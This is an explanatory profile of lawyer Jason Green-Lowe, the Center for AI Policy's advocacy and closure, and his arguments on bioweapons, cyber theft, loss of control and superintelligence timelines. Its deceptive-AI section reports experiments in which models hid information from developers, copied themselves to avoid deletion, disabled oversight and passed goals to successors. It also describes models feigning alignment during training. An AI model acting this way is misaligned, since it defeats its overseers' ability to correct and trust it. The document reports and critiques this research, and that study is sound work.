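# Jason Green-Lowe on catastrophic AI risk, loss of control and timelines

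## Who Jason Green-Lowe is and what the Center for AI Policy was

Jason Green-Lowe is a lawyer who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington that from 2023 to 2025 asked the US Congress for binding safety rules on the most advanced artificial intelligence. He believed that such systems could kill very large numbers of people or permanently take control away from humanity, and that commercial pressure would prevent the companies building them from restraining themselves. He thought Congress was the only institution strong enough to overrule those companies and steady enough for its decisions to last. CAIP drafted a model bill that would have required developers to get a government permit before releasing their most capable systems. Congress did not pass it, and CAIP ran out of money in 2025.

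### From product safety cases to AI

Green-Lowe earned a degree in political science at Yale and graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010. He then worked for small firms, representing plaintiffs with claims over injuries, dismissals and evictions. Some of this work was product safety litigation. Later he advised nonprofits on legal compliance, including homeless shelters whose federal funding came with bewildering rules. He has also done some data science, building models to predict housing prices, fines and election results. He was modest about this work, but he had coded neural networks (the layered statistical models behind modern AI) himself and thought he understood them well enough to explain them to policymakers.

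Green-Lowe says his legal jobs shaped his approach to AI policy. In litigation he saw how often forbidden conduct continues anyway, so he tried to write a bill with few loopholes. In compliance work he saw how red tape affects the people who must deal with it, so he tried to keep the bill's burdens small. Those aims are in tension, and much of the later argument about CAIP's bill is over whether he achieved both.

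In May 2025 Green-Lowe also said he had been a rationalist and an effective altruist for fifteen years. Rationalists are a loose community of people who try to reason more clearly, many of whom have long worried about AI. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. CAIP sought much of its funding from donors in and around these communities, and it closed because they lost interest.

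### The "stop button"

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. Its launch statement named Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. The group's first goal was to give the US government what it called "stop button" capacity. Its founders reasoned that preventing an AI catastrophe would probably require governments to hold back unsafe development for several years, and that a government could do this only if it had already secured computing resources, understood the risks and was prepared to shut projects down. CAIP therefore proposed a federal authority that would build this readiness in advance and could use emergency powers in a clear crisis.

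CAIP wanted to turn ideas into legislative text straight away, while many organisations in the field were still developing ideas and gathering influence to use later. It also differed from other groups in telling policymakers openly that the risk of human extinction was the reason for its proposals. A former CAIP staff member, writing after the closure, thought the field had lost something important in both respects. The staff member knew of no advocacy group still working on concrete legislative frameworks that could greatly reduce the risk, and of none that focused fully on catastrophic risk and called it that instead of using more palatable language.

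CAIP still supported a "stop button" for AI after its founding team had left. In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP was not asking for a pause in AI development, but that the government should be able to impose one if it ever decided to. He noted that the government did not even have a list of the country's data centers at the time.

### Six people, then ten

Much of the volunteer team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023. Green-Lowe, whom CAIP had hired to write legislation, became executive director and kept doing that work. He also recruited and managed the staff, and he wrote every funding application until October 2024. CAIP had five or fewer full-time employees for most of its first year. It reached its full staff of ten in January 2025, and Green-Lowe estimated that the average over its lifetime was about six.

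The bare minimum budget for the team of ten was about $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) has described its supporters as mostly individual donors, several of whom made their fortunes in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It did not name them. Its seed money came through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype. CAIP refused money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware.

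By May 2025, Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices. CAIP had also held 20 events and published 14 research papers and 122 blog posts. A typical meeting lasted half an hour and was with the aide who handled AI policy for a member, with another about once a quarter. Green-Lowe was startled by how many of these aides had never heard that AI might threaten public safety on a catastrophic scale. In February 2025, CAIP brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks on live systems, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour.

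It is hard to tell how much this changed. The 406 meetings measure only access, and Green-Lowe conceded that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide. He pointed instead to repeat meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, and to three cases in which an office accepted CAIP's edits to a draft bill. None of the three bills passed, in a Congress that passed very little. He would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington custom, so outsiders cannot check the claim. CAIP also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and was the only listed endorser of one on screening orders for synthetic DNA. When asked whether the work had made a difference, the former staff member said "we don't really know", and thought CAIP's value lay mostly in relationships that would have been useful later.

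Green-Lowe made the same bet in his own strategy. He wanted lawmakers to have a familiar plan ready when a mass movement or an AI disaster pushed them to act, and he did not expect Congress to pass CAIP's bill in any particular year. An organisation with this strategy has little to show its donors until that pressure comes.

### Why CAIP closed

Green-Lowe recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after one half-hour video call, and that his main difficulty was finding people to hire. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. He applied without success to Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and to seven other funders and individual donors. By May CAIP had about $150,000 in the bank, little more than one month's costs, and he appealed to the public for donations.

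His explanation was that CAIP's reputation among funders had quietly collapsed and that nobody would tell him why. Some funders told him that they saw more promising opportunities, some that they no longer believed in politics as a route to AI safety, and some that third parties had spoken poorly of CAIP. None gave him a specific criticism of its work. In later comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Green-Lowe cited as a further cause that Larsen had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had given this far too much weight. Donors eventually told him that other groups were more cost-effective, but could not or would not say which effects those groups achieved for less money. He wrote that he would probably have accepted the judgment if someone had shown him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic.

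He also criticized funders more generally in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from 2025. He argued that academic researchers dominate the staff of the major funders and that these funders judge grants by informal and subjective methods. As a result, he said, the field has about three governance researchers for every advocate. Before publishing the last post, he sent it to the five largest institutional donors. Several people there corrected details, but he did not think the corrections affected his main point.

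The former staff member agreed with much of this, and estimated that less than 3% of the money spent on AI safety goes to direct advocacy. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1% to 15%, because many grants never become public. But in the shutdown account, the former staff member also put part of the blame on CAIP. Several people had said that CAIP hired too quickly, put staff in roles that did not suit them, and lacked other skills, including technical expertise. The restructuring that followed only partly helped. Without a clear direction, people inside the group had different ideas of how to pursue its mission, and two founding members left early. After talking to people who knew the funding world, the author came to think these mistakes had mattered more than they first seemed to.

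Both accounts come from inside CAIP, and they are compatible. Green-Lowe reported what funders told him directly, while his colleague reported what people said afterwards, when it was easier to be candid. Funders may well have had specific doubts that they did not tell him. Green-Lowe's own account also gives the hiring criticism some support. He recalled recruiting in 2024 as fast as he could find suitable people, and said that candidates who would accept CAIP's lowest salaries tended to have serious and obvious problems. It seems that CAIP had real weaknesses and that its funders gave it little chance to respond to concerns about them. None of this is much evidence about whether Green-Lowe was right about AI, because donors who declined to fund CAIP were judging the organisation and its method, and many of them shared its fears.

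CAIP has not dissolved and keeps its status as a 501(c)(4), the American tax category for nonprofits that may lobby heavily but whose donors get no tax deduction. On its home page, CAIP invites anyone who would like to revive it to get in touch. After the closure, a network that trains young advocates continued, as did Green-Lowe's free reviews of draft legislation.

He has since moved to MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. His MATS profile, *Jason Green-Lowe*, describes him as a senior research manager with a particular interest in helping scholars make their policy and governance research more useful. MATS still had him on its team page in late November 2026. The job fits his earlier complaint that most governance research was too abstract to help anyone in politics. He set out his case on AI risk in writings from 2024 and 2025, before the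 events of 2026 that now test it.

### Which texts are his

Not all of CAIP's many publications show what Green-Lowe personally believed. His signed forum posts and comments, his op-eds, and the statements that journalists or press officers quoted from him do. The 66 items on his CAIP staff page, the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe*, are also evidence. They run from April 2024 to April 2025. About forty are opinion pieces, including his essays *AI Is Lying to Us About How Powerful It Is*, on deceptive AI, and *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI*, on the pace of progress. About twenty more are press releases, and the rest are mostly letters and formal comments to government. He stood behind all of these, but the opinion pieces are better evidence of his own views because press releases are written for an institution and worded for an audience.

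Everything else from CAIP, including the launch statement from Larsen's time as chief executive and research reports by other staff, shows only the organisation's position. The model bills are a partial exception because Green-Lowe was responsible for writing and editing them, although they carry CAIP's name. They also make concessions to what Congress might accept, so a provision's absence from a bill doesn't prove that he thought it unnecessary.

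### The terms of the argument

Green-Lowe wanted to regulate only *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. This includes the newest large models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, but not programs that predict housing prices, like the ones he once built. Lawmakers use the term in much the same way, for a small group of models that could cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). According to the same article, the term is hard to define, and too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models.

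*Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system that outdid the best scientists, lawyers and military planners at their own jobs would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

AI can cause harm through *misuse*, when people use a system to do damage. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, mentions a September 2026 Anthropic report on criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. AI can also cause harm through *misalignment*, when a system pursues something other than what its makers or the public want, even if no user intends harm. One example, which Barrett also describes, is a July 2026 episode in which swarms of autonomous AI agents from OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. Barrett does not side with the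 people who predict doom, and he regards the apocalyptic talk of AI executives as misdirection, but he treats both events as understandable grounds for public worry.

In May 2025, the three dangers Green-Lowe put first were bioweapons, an intelligence explosion and gradual disempowerment. An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work and decisions, with no single moment of takeover. He added that most AI models do not make any of these dangers much more likely.

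## The dangers he named: bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

In March 2024, fourteen months before he listed those three dangers, Green-Lowe divided the risks of AI into two kinds in *Robocalls Are the Least of Our AI Worries* (2024), an op-ed for the Washington newspaper The Hill. President Biden had just called for a ban on AI voice impersonation in his State of the Union address, and Green-Lowe thought this missed the scale of the problem. He took the two dangers from a report by Gladstone AI, a contractor that trains federal officials, which the State Department had released that month. The first was that AI might design or even carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The second was that developers might permanently lose control of their systems, which could then copy themselves and compete with humans for energy and resources. Green-Lowe added that even friendly AIs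 would be rivals if they were smarter than us, and that he "would prefer not to live in a zoo."

That op-ed mostly relayed other people's warnings. He gave his own reasoning in later pieces, where he wrote at length about deceptive AI but little about bioweapons. When he wrote about hacking, he was mostly concerned with theft.

### Bioweapons and the DNA bill

Some companies make DNA to order and post it to customers. In May 2025 Green-Lowe described how terrorists might soon exploit this trade. An AI model would help them design a harmful protein, and a supplier would make the material without knowing what it was for. The attackers would then need less scientific skill and less equipment.

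The Nucleic Acid Screening Act targeted the second step. It would have provided $5 million to develop know-your-customer procedures, which sellers of synthetic DNA could use to check who was buying. As Green-Lowe described it, the bill put no limits on AI models. He still ranked it as probably the second most important bill of 2024 on biological risks from AI, and he thought it "pretty insane" that no other group had joined CAIP in endorsing it. The bill was cheap and fairly uncontroversial. He worried that when public advocates don't endorse such a bill, members of Congress conclude that experts see no important risk and save their political capital for something else.

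Checking the buyer has the advantage of working even if nobody recognises the sequence as dangerous. Recognition may well get harder. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, and his colleagues have asked whether it is easier to prompt a language model to design a new harmful function or to use AI to detect one that nobody has seen before. Endy told The Washington Times (2025) that he was still not sure. Customer checks don't depend on the answer, although they would do little against a buyer with respectable credentials.

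Other specialists share the basic worry. Harvard's Belfer Center holds that AI can reduce the expertise, time and cost needed to design or make biological weapons. It adds that the same tools speed up drug discovery and the design of mRNA medicines, so restricting them would also hinder that work. Pannu (2025), who works on AI and biological risk, advised a House committee to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define the narrow group of biological models that endanger society. Green-Lowe aimed his laws at frontier AI, so a specialised protein-design program could fall outside them however dangerous it was. DNA screening might still catch what that program produced, so this small bill covered a gap in his larger plan.

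By June 2026, some much more powerful people were calling for action. AI CERTs' *AI Biosecurity Risks Drive Urgent Congressional Action* (2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories of an appeal to Congress. According to *US Politics Pulse*, AI chiefs including both asked for mandatory DNA screening and warned that AI can outperform virologists with doctorates on laboratory questions. This supports Green-Lowe's complaint that advocates had neglected the issue in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about the danger itself. Answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, and AI companies have an obvious reason to favor a rule that applies to DNA suppliers. Anthropic's September 2026 report of users designing pathogens is more direct evidence, at least that people will try to use AI this way.

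### Cyberattacks and stolen models

The May 2025 list leaves out cyberattacks, although Green-Lowe had already written about hacking. In August 2024, after attending DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, he wrote *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Cybersecurity* (2024). He had done little hacking since middle school and was startled by how cheaply a stranger could get into an office or a computer.

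The danger in that essay is theft. Green-Lowe expected that by the end of 2024 developers would be spending $1 billion on computing to train some models, far more than a bank robber usually gets away with, so even an elaborate break-in would be worth the trouble. Foreign governments also had reasons to steal. An intelligence officer told him that a Chinese citizen at an American technology company would have no real choice if the Communist Party ordered them to take a model. He also described a conference talk about flaws in Amazon's cloud services that, from February to June 2024, could have let outsiders steal or tamper with AI training data. The Manhattan Project had failed to protect the secrets of the atom bomb even in the middle of a desert, and he thought it absurd to expect several private companies working in the open to do better.

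This is good evidence that ordinary corporate security is weak, but it shows much less about AI in particular, because none of his examples is the theft of a leading model and the claim about Chinese employees rests on one unnamed officer. His correspondingly modest request was that the largest AI companies be required to report what, if anything, they were doing to improve their security.

His other writing mentions attacks made with AI only briefly. They are in the list he took from Gladstone, and in December 2024 he predicted that future AIs would be better at hacking into essential infrastructure. He feared both kinds of harm but explained only one in detail. He didn't say why he left cyberattacks off his May 2025 list. He may have kept that list for the outcomes he feared most, and thought of hacking mainly as a way for a rival state to get a dangerous model or for a rogue AI to gain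 power.

The events of 2026 make the omission more noticeable. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. *The AI Security Landscape*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, argues that today's cyber capabilities continue a longstanding trend rather than mark an unexpected jump, though it accepts that they pose credible risks. If so, an attentive observer could have foreseen the danger in May 2025, when Green-Lowe left it off his list.

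*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among politicians after the Mythos announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls three days after Anthropic released Fable, a slimmed-down version of Mythos. Anthropic disabled the model worldwide, and the government reversed its decision eighteen days later, according to AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*. Green-Lowe had barely developed the danger of cyberattacks, but it influenced Washington more than the dangers he put first.

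His concern about theft has held up better. After Mythos, a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked the White House for a national security strategy on frontier AI. Its proposals included stronger protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*. A model that is good at hacking is also worth stealing, so the dangers of theft and cyberattacks are hard to separate. The same skills can help defenders, though. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect AI to strengthen security in the long run if people invest and coordinate. Nadya Bliss, a co-author, warned that without the right incentives, security will keep getting less attention than the release of new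 capabilities. Green-Lowe made much the same complaint about AI companies.

### Deceptive AI

Congress was more willing to hear about terrorists than about AI escaping its developers' control. Green-Lowe pointed out that its two main reports on AI used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as unsupported by rigorous evidence. He had talked about superintelligence from the start. In December 2023, he and his colleague Jakub Kraus discussed how people might approach creating it more cautiously on The Bayesian Conspiracy podcast, in the episode *The Center for AI Policy talks government regulation* (2023).

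His argument has two parts. The first, an old idea he credits to the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Marvin Minsky, is that almost any goal, even solving a maths problem, is easier to reach with more power and resources. A system that pursues a harmless goal hard enough therefore has a reason to seek both.

The second part, from *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), explains why training might not remove this tendency. Developers correct their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which reviewers look at thousands of responses and training makes the ones they like more common. Green-Lowe thought this worked reasonably well while the reviewers were cleverer than the model, but that a cleverer model could pretend to accept their guidance and then pursue its own goals after release. He compared it to a teenager who tells the adults what they want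 to hear and then sneaks out of the house. If a government asked such a system to hack an enemy or design bioweapons, the system might instead hack its owners or release plagues at home.

That essay conflates mistakes with deception. Some of its examples are chatbots that invent peace treaties and image programs that misidentify people. These systems are making errors, such as confusing Italy with North Korea, rather than scheming against anyone. Better accuracy would fix such errors but wouldn't prevent deception. To show that deception was a real problem, Green-Lowe needed evidence of models that act against their developers and conceal it.

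He thought he had found it by December. *AI Is Lying to Us About How Powerful It Is* (2024) draws on experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. He reported these results:

| Model | Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Misfiled emails to keep information from its developers | 22% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus | Tried to pass its own goals to the model that would replace it | 15%, succeeding in 5% |
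| Google's Gemini 1.5 | Copied itself when it suspected that developers would delete it | 7% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | Disabled the oversight of its own behaviour | 3% |

In spite of the title, none of the four is a case of a model hiding its abilities, though Apollo tested for that too.

Green-Lowe called this hard evidence that the newest models "sometimes spontaneously try to escape from human control". The word "spontaneously" overstates the findings. In the original paper, *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo gave the models a goal and put them in artificial situations where scheming would help achieve it. In many of the tests, they also told the model to pursue that goal at all costs. The goals therefore came mostly from the experimenters, whereas Green-Lowe's essay implies they were the models' own. The percentages apply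 to these staged conflicts and don't measure how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use.

The experiments still matter for his argument because the researchers had not told the models to deceive anyone; the models arrived at deception on their own as a means to the goal. A few schemed even without the extra push. Green-Lowe stressed that developers had trained these models extensively to be honest and harmless. He also expected some people to build dangerous systems on purpose. His example was ChaosGPT, a program released in 2023 with the declared goal of destroying humanity. It was mostly a joke, but he thought that among the world's millions of programmers, someone would always find such a joke funny enough to make it real.

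The developers' calm reaction disturbed him more than the results did. He accused OpenAI of letting its model keep scheming while it invested in more powerful ones, and he rated Anthropic only slightly better, for hiring more safety researchers. He wanted the law to require a developer to keep testing until its model at least seemed to have mostly stopped scheming. But this proposal is hard to reconcile with his own warning that a clever enough AI will behave well whenever it thinks someone is watching. If he was right, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety as models improve, which is when the law would depend on it most.

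### The evidence from 2026

In December 2024 Green-Lowe thought AI models were only beginning to act as agents. He expected them to get better at long-term planning, which would make them more likely to think of schemes and carry them out. The July 2026 episode, in which OpenAI's agents hacked into another company's systems, fits his prediction about what models would be able to do.

The break-in is much weaker evidence that models have lasting goals of their own and wait for a chance to pursue them, because it does not by itself show what the agents were trying to achieve. But loss of control had by then become a mainstream political issue. Two months before the midterm elections, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals. Recent cyber incidents had added to their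 concern that developers could lose control of frontier models.

### Three speeds of losing control

How much a government could do about a loss of control depends on how quickly it happens. In May 2025 Green-Lowe described three possibilities. Some kinds of disempowerment would be gradual enough for Congress to pass ordinary laws. Some intelligence explosions would be too fast for any realistic response to change their course. In between, a rogue AI or a reckless developer might need a few days or weeks to seize power, and this was the case where he thought emergency powers would help.

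The middle case includes takeovers by people as well as by machines. Green-Lowe had worried about this before. His CAIP staff page lists an October 2024 essay on Sam Altman's "craving for power", whose message was that no man, woman or machine should have so much power over the future of AI. He also acknowledged that his proposals would not help once the fastest kind of takeover had begun. But he did not estimate how likely each speed was, and the value of emergency powers depends heavily on those odds. They would rarely matter if most of the danger came from the fastest and slowest takeovers.

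He wrote most about slow loss of control in *AI Tech Will Take Center Stage in the Super Bowl LIX Ads* (2025), which discusses a paper on gradual disempowerment by David Duvenaud and other computer scientists. The process begins with conveniences like those advertised, such as an AI that plans a holiday, and ends with AIs making the most important decisions about investment, media and government. Competition drives each step. If companies run by AI get better results, the share prices of companies run by people will fall, and managers who insist on keeping humans in charge will lose out to those who don't. People would lose power even if every AI involved obeyed the law and behaved reasonably well. Green-Lowe thought that over a few decades AI might come to control nearly all resources, and even smart, hard-working people might be unable to afford basic necessities.

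This argument does not depend on deception, so doubts about the Apollo experiments don't weaken it. Its weakness is that it assumes nothing would interrupt the process. Voters and owners might decide to keep certain decisions for humans even if that had disadvantages, and Green-Lowe didn't explain why they would fail everywhere. The survey he cited as evidence also fits the argument poorly, because it describes a sudden event. By his account, the 2,778 machine learning experts surveyed put a 16% chance on superintelligent AI completely disempowering humanity when it arrives. In May 2025 he conceded that it would take a great many lost jobs to add up to total disempowerment, and he treated the early losses mainly as a sign of how capable AI had become.

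The essay is also in tension with his three speeds. He said that the slow case would leave time for normal legislation, but in the essay governments are among the institutions that hand their decisions to AI. His example was Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which was reportedly planning to use AI to look for waste in federal spending. He thought this was one step away from AI deciding which programs to fund. Even with decades to act, a legislature could already depend on AI systems by the time it tried to restrain them.

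## How soon he expected superintelligence, and why that made law urgent

In November 2024, Green-Lowe thought superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027 or 2028 if AI kept improving at its recent pace, and in the mid-2030s if progress slowed. He thought Congress would need years to pass a safety law and put it into effect, so he wanted the work to start at once.

### The scaling essay

Green-Lowe made his main case in *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024). The paper replies to anonymous researchers who had been telling the press that the newest models were disappointing their makers. It begins with scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model's error falls as computing power, data and size grow. He argued that these formulas had been reliable enough for developers to predict how much better a model would be if they spent more on it.

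The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Orion, was not reliably better than its predecessor at tasks such as coding, and Bloomberg had reported that Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's own expectations. Green-Lowe replied that nobody outside these companies knew how much data, electricity and computing power had gone into the models. If Google had used ten times the resources and seen no improvement, that would count against the scaling laws, but if it had skimped on resources, the laws would predict a weak model.

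He was more suspicious of Ilya Sutskever, a startup co-founder who told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Sutskever's company could not afford to compete with the largest AI companies on hardware, so he had an interest in claiming that clever methods mattered more than money.

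Because the figures were missing, the reports did not show that scaling had failed, but Green-Lowe had no evidence that the developers had held back. His defense of the formula also supported his dates less than he suggested. When an OpenAI researcher warned that more advanced models might become too expensive to build, Green-Lowe answered that investors would merely be pausing at one point along the line. Such a pause would be consistent with the formula, but it would delay superintelligence just as a broken scaling law would.

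Green-Lowe then assumed that the slowdown was real and argued that his conclusion still followed. He borrowed the next step from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor. GPT-2 could sometimes write a few coherent sentences, while GPT-4, built with roughly 10,000 times the resources, did very well on high-school exams. Another 10,000-fold increase would produce a model 100 million times the size of GPT-2. Green-Lowe expected such a model to imitate first-rate hardware engineers and machine learning researchers. A thousand of these "virtual engineers" in a data center would look for ways to make themselves more intelligent, which would speed up progress further. He thought hurricanes, hardware failures and chip shortages could delay this outcome but not prevent it.

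The essay gives no calculation for its dates, but a rough one is easy to reconstruct. OpenAI released GPT-2 in early 2019 and GPT-4 in early 2023, so the first 10,000-fold increase took about four years, which is roughly tenfold each year. A second increase of that size would take until 2027 at the same pace, or twelve years, until 2035, at a third of the pace. His mid-2030s date therefore allows for a fairly severe slowdown, but not for a long plateau.

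### What a scaling law predicts

The weakest step is the one from lower error to an AI that can do research. The graph in Green-Lowe's essay compares a model's predicted and actual error rates, and error is all that a scaling law covers. A simple version looks like this:

error = floor + A × C^(−0.05)

C is the computing power used in training and A is a constant. The floor is the error that no amount of computing power can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, using 10,000 times the computing power multiplies the reducible part of the error by 10,000^(−0.05), or about 0.63. A second 10,000-fold increase reduces it to about 0.40 of its original size. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the computing power.

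We can't tell from this formula whether a model with 37% less reducible error can run a research project. Green-Lowe argued by analogy that because the last 10,000-fold increase brought a huge jump in ability, the next one should too. That was a reasonable guess, but it rests on one comparison and lacks the precision he admired in the scaling laws.

Later models with similar error can still differ considerably in ability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, the standard measure of this error, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Even so, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent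 research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, comes closer to Green-Lowe's view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. On that view, falling prediction error is the best sign of where AI is going, though it doesn't show which abilities will appear or when.

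### The slowdown that did not come

By December 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the reports of AI "hitting a wall" were true only in a narrow sense. In remarks that Willison quoted on his blog, Clark agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But developers had found that they could also improve results by giving a trained model more computing power while it worked on a problem.

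Green-Lowe was right to dispute claims that AI progress was slowing, because it was already accelerating. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI abilities had grown almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. Green-Lowe attributed the pace to ever larger training runs, but Epoch AI links the acceleration to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

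Pretraining progress sped up again in 2026. OpenAI published the loss, or prediction error, of 13 models on its own code, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Two broader indices of AI ability showed no such break, according to a Swedish news item, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This is another reason not to infer ability directly from loss.

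In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, suggests a less dramatic explanation for the sudden fall, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, the press reports of 2024 were right that something had stalled, and Green-Lowe was right to ask whether the disappointing models had received more resources. gw offers this only as the default explanation until someone finds a better one.

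### AI that improves AI

An intelligence explosion was the last step in Green-Lowe's argument, and in 2024 he could only speculate about it. By late 2026 METR had measured parts of it. One measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time people need to do them. In METR's original plot this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast while becoming harder to measure.

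The progress is clearest in work such as coding, where a computer can check the answers. Research also requires judgment about what is worth doing, and the models did badly at that. When METR had them design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Green-Lowe's virtual engineers would need this judgment as well as coding skill.

AI already speeds up research without that ability. METR examined the effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR found that capabilities had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that full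 recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, might be less than a year away. METR's assessment is the best evidence so far for the last step of Green-Lowe's argument, but outsiders cannot examine most of it because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A twofold speed-up doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, however. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, that labor has to produce more effective research, and that research has to make AI better again. The loop can weaken at any step. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so even a million AI engineers could be held up by a shortage of chips. Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest version of this objection, but not the version in which the shortage comes later.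 He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. Green-Lowe's essay assumes without argument that automating AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### His dates, and the missing probability

His forecasts got more specific during 2024. *There's Nothing Hypothetical About Genius-Level AI* (April 2024) responded to a business strategist who doubted that advanced machine intelligence would give any country an edge, and to a McKinsey report that put it decades away. It said there was no special reason why the major powers could not have genius-level military AI within five to ten years. It was more confident about ordinary commercial software but vaguer about the date, saying that such software would almost certainly offer genius-level advice "within a generation".

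Aschenbrenner published his argument that June. In *Influential Safety Researcher Sounds Alarm on OpenAI's Failure to Take Security Seriously* (2024), Green-Lowe praised it as thorough and evidence-based and repeated its claim that AI would become dramatically more capable by 2027. He then gave the dates in the November essay. In April 2025, when the Center for AI Policy (2025) announced its new model bill, he said the largest models would likely be "smarter and more powerful than their human controllers" within the next few years.

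A month later he sounded less certain. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), the fourth post in his series on advocacy, he wrote that nobody knew whether superintelligence would arrive in 2027, 2037 or 2047. He noted that experts had repeatedly failed to foresee what AI would soon do, from winning at Go to writing useful code, and concluded that nobody could be confident superintelligence was far off. Their record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but it also casts doubt on confident predictions of fast progress, a point he mentioned less.

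Green-Lowe's essays and posts on the subject give no probability of catastrophe, and no interview is known to give one. In his post on advocacy, he values a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths at $1 trillion, but he chose that number to illustrate a calculation. The post's passing references to an engineered pandemic in 2028 and to AI "eating the world" in 2032 are also illustrative. He thought a precise estimate was unnecessary because even a small chance of a catastrophe on that scale would justify some regulation.

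*AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and produces a crisis within two years. It urged readers to take the timeline seriously, but said the country had to act whether superintelligence came "in one year or ten". It does not mention that Thomas Larsen, CAIP's first chief executive, co-wrote the scenario. The piece is not listed on Green-Lowe's CAIP staff page, so it is evidence only of the organisation's position.

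Forecasts have since moved in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, had a median date of 2027 when the scenario was published. By his 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he had moved it to 2029 and gave a 10–20% chance of a long plateau. Mowshowitz later judged, based on METR's findings at Anthropic, that events were several months ahead of the scenario.

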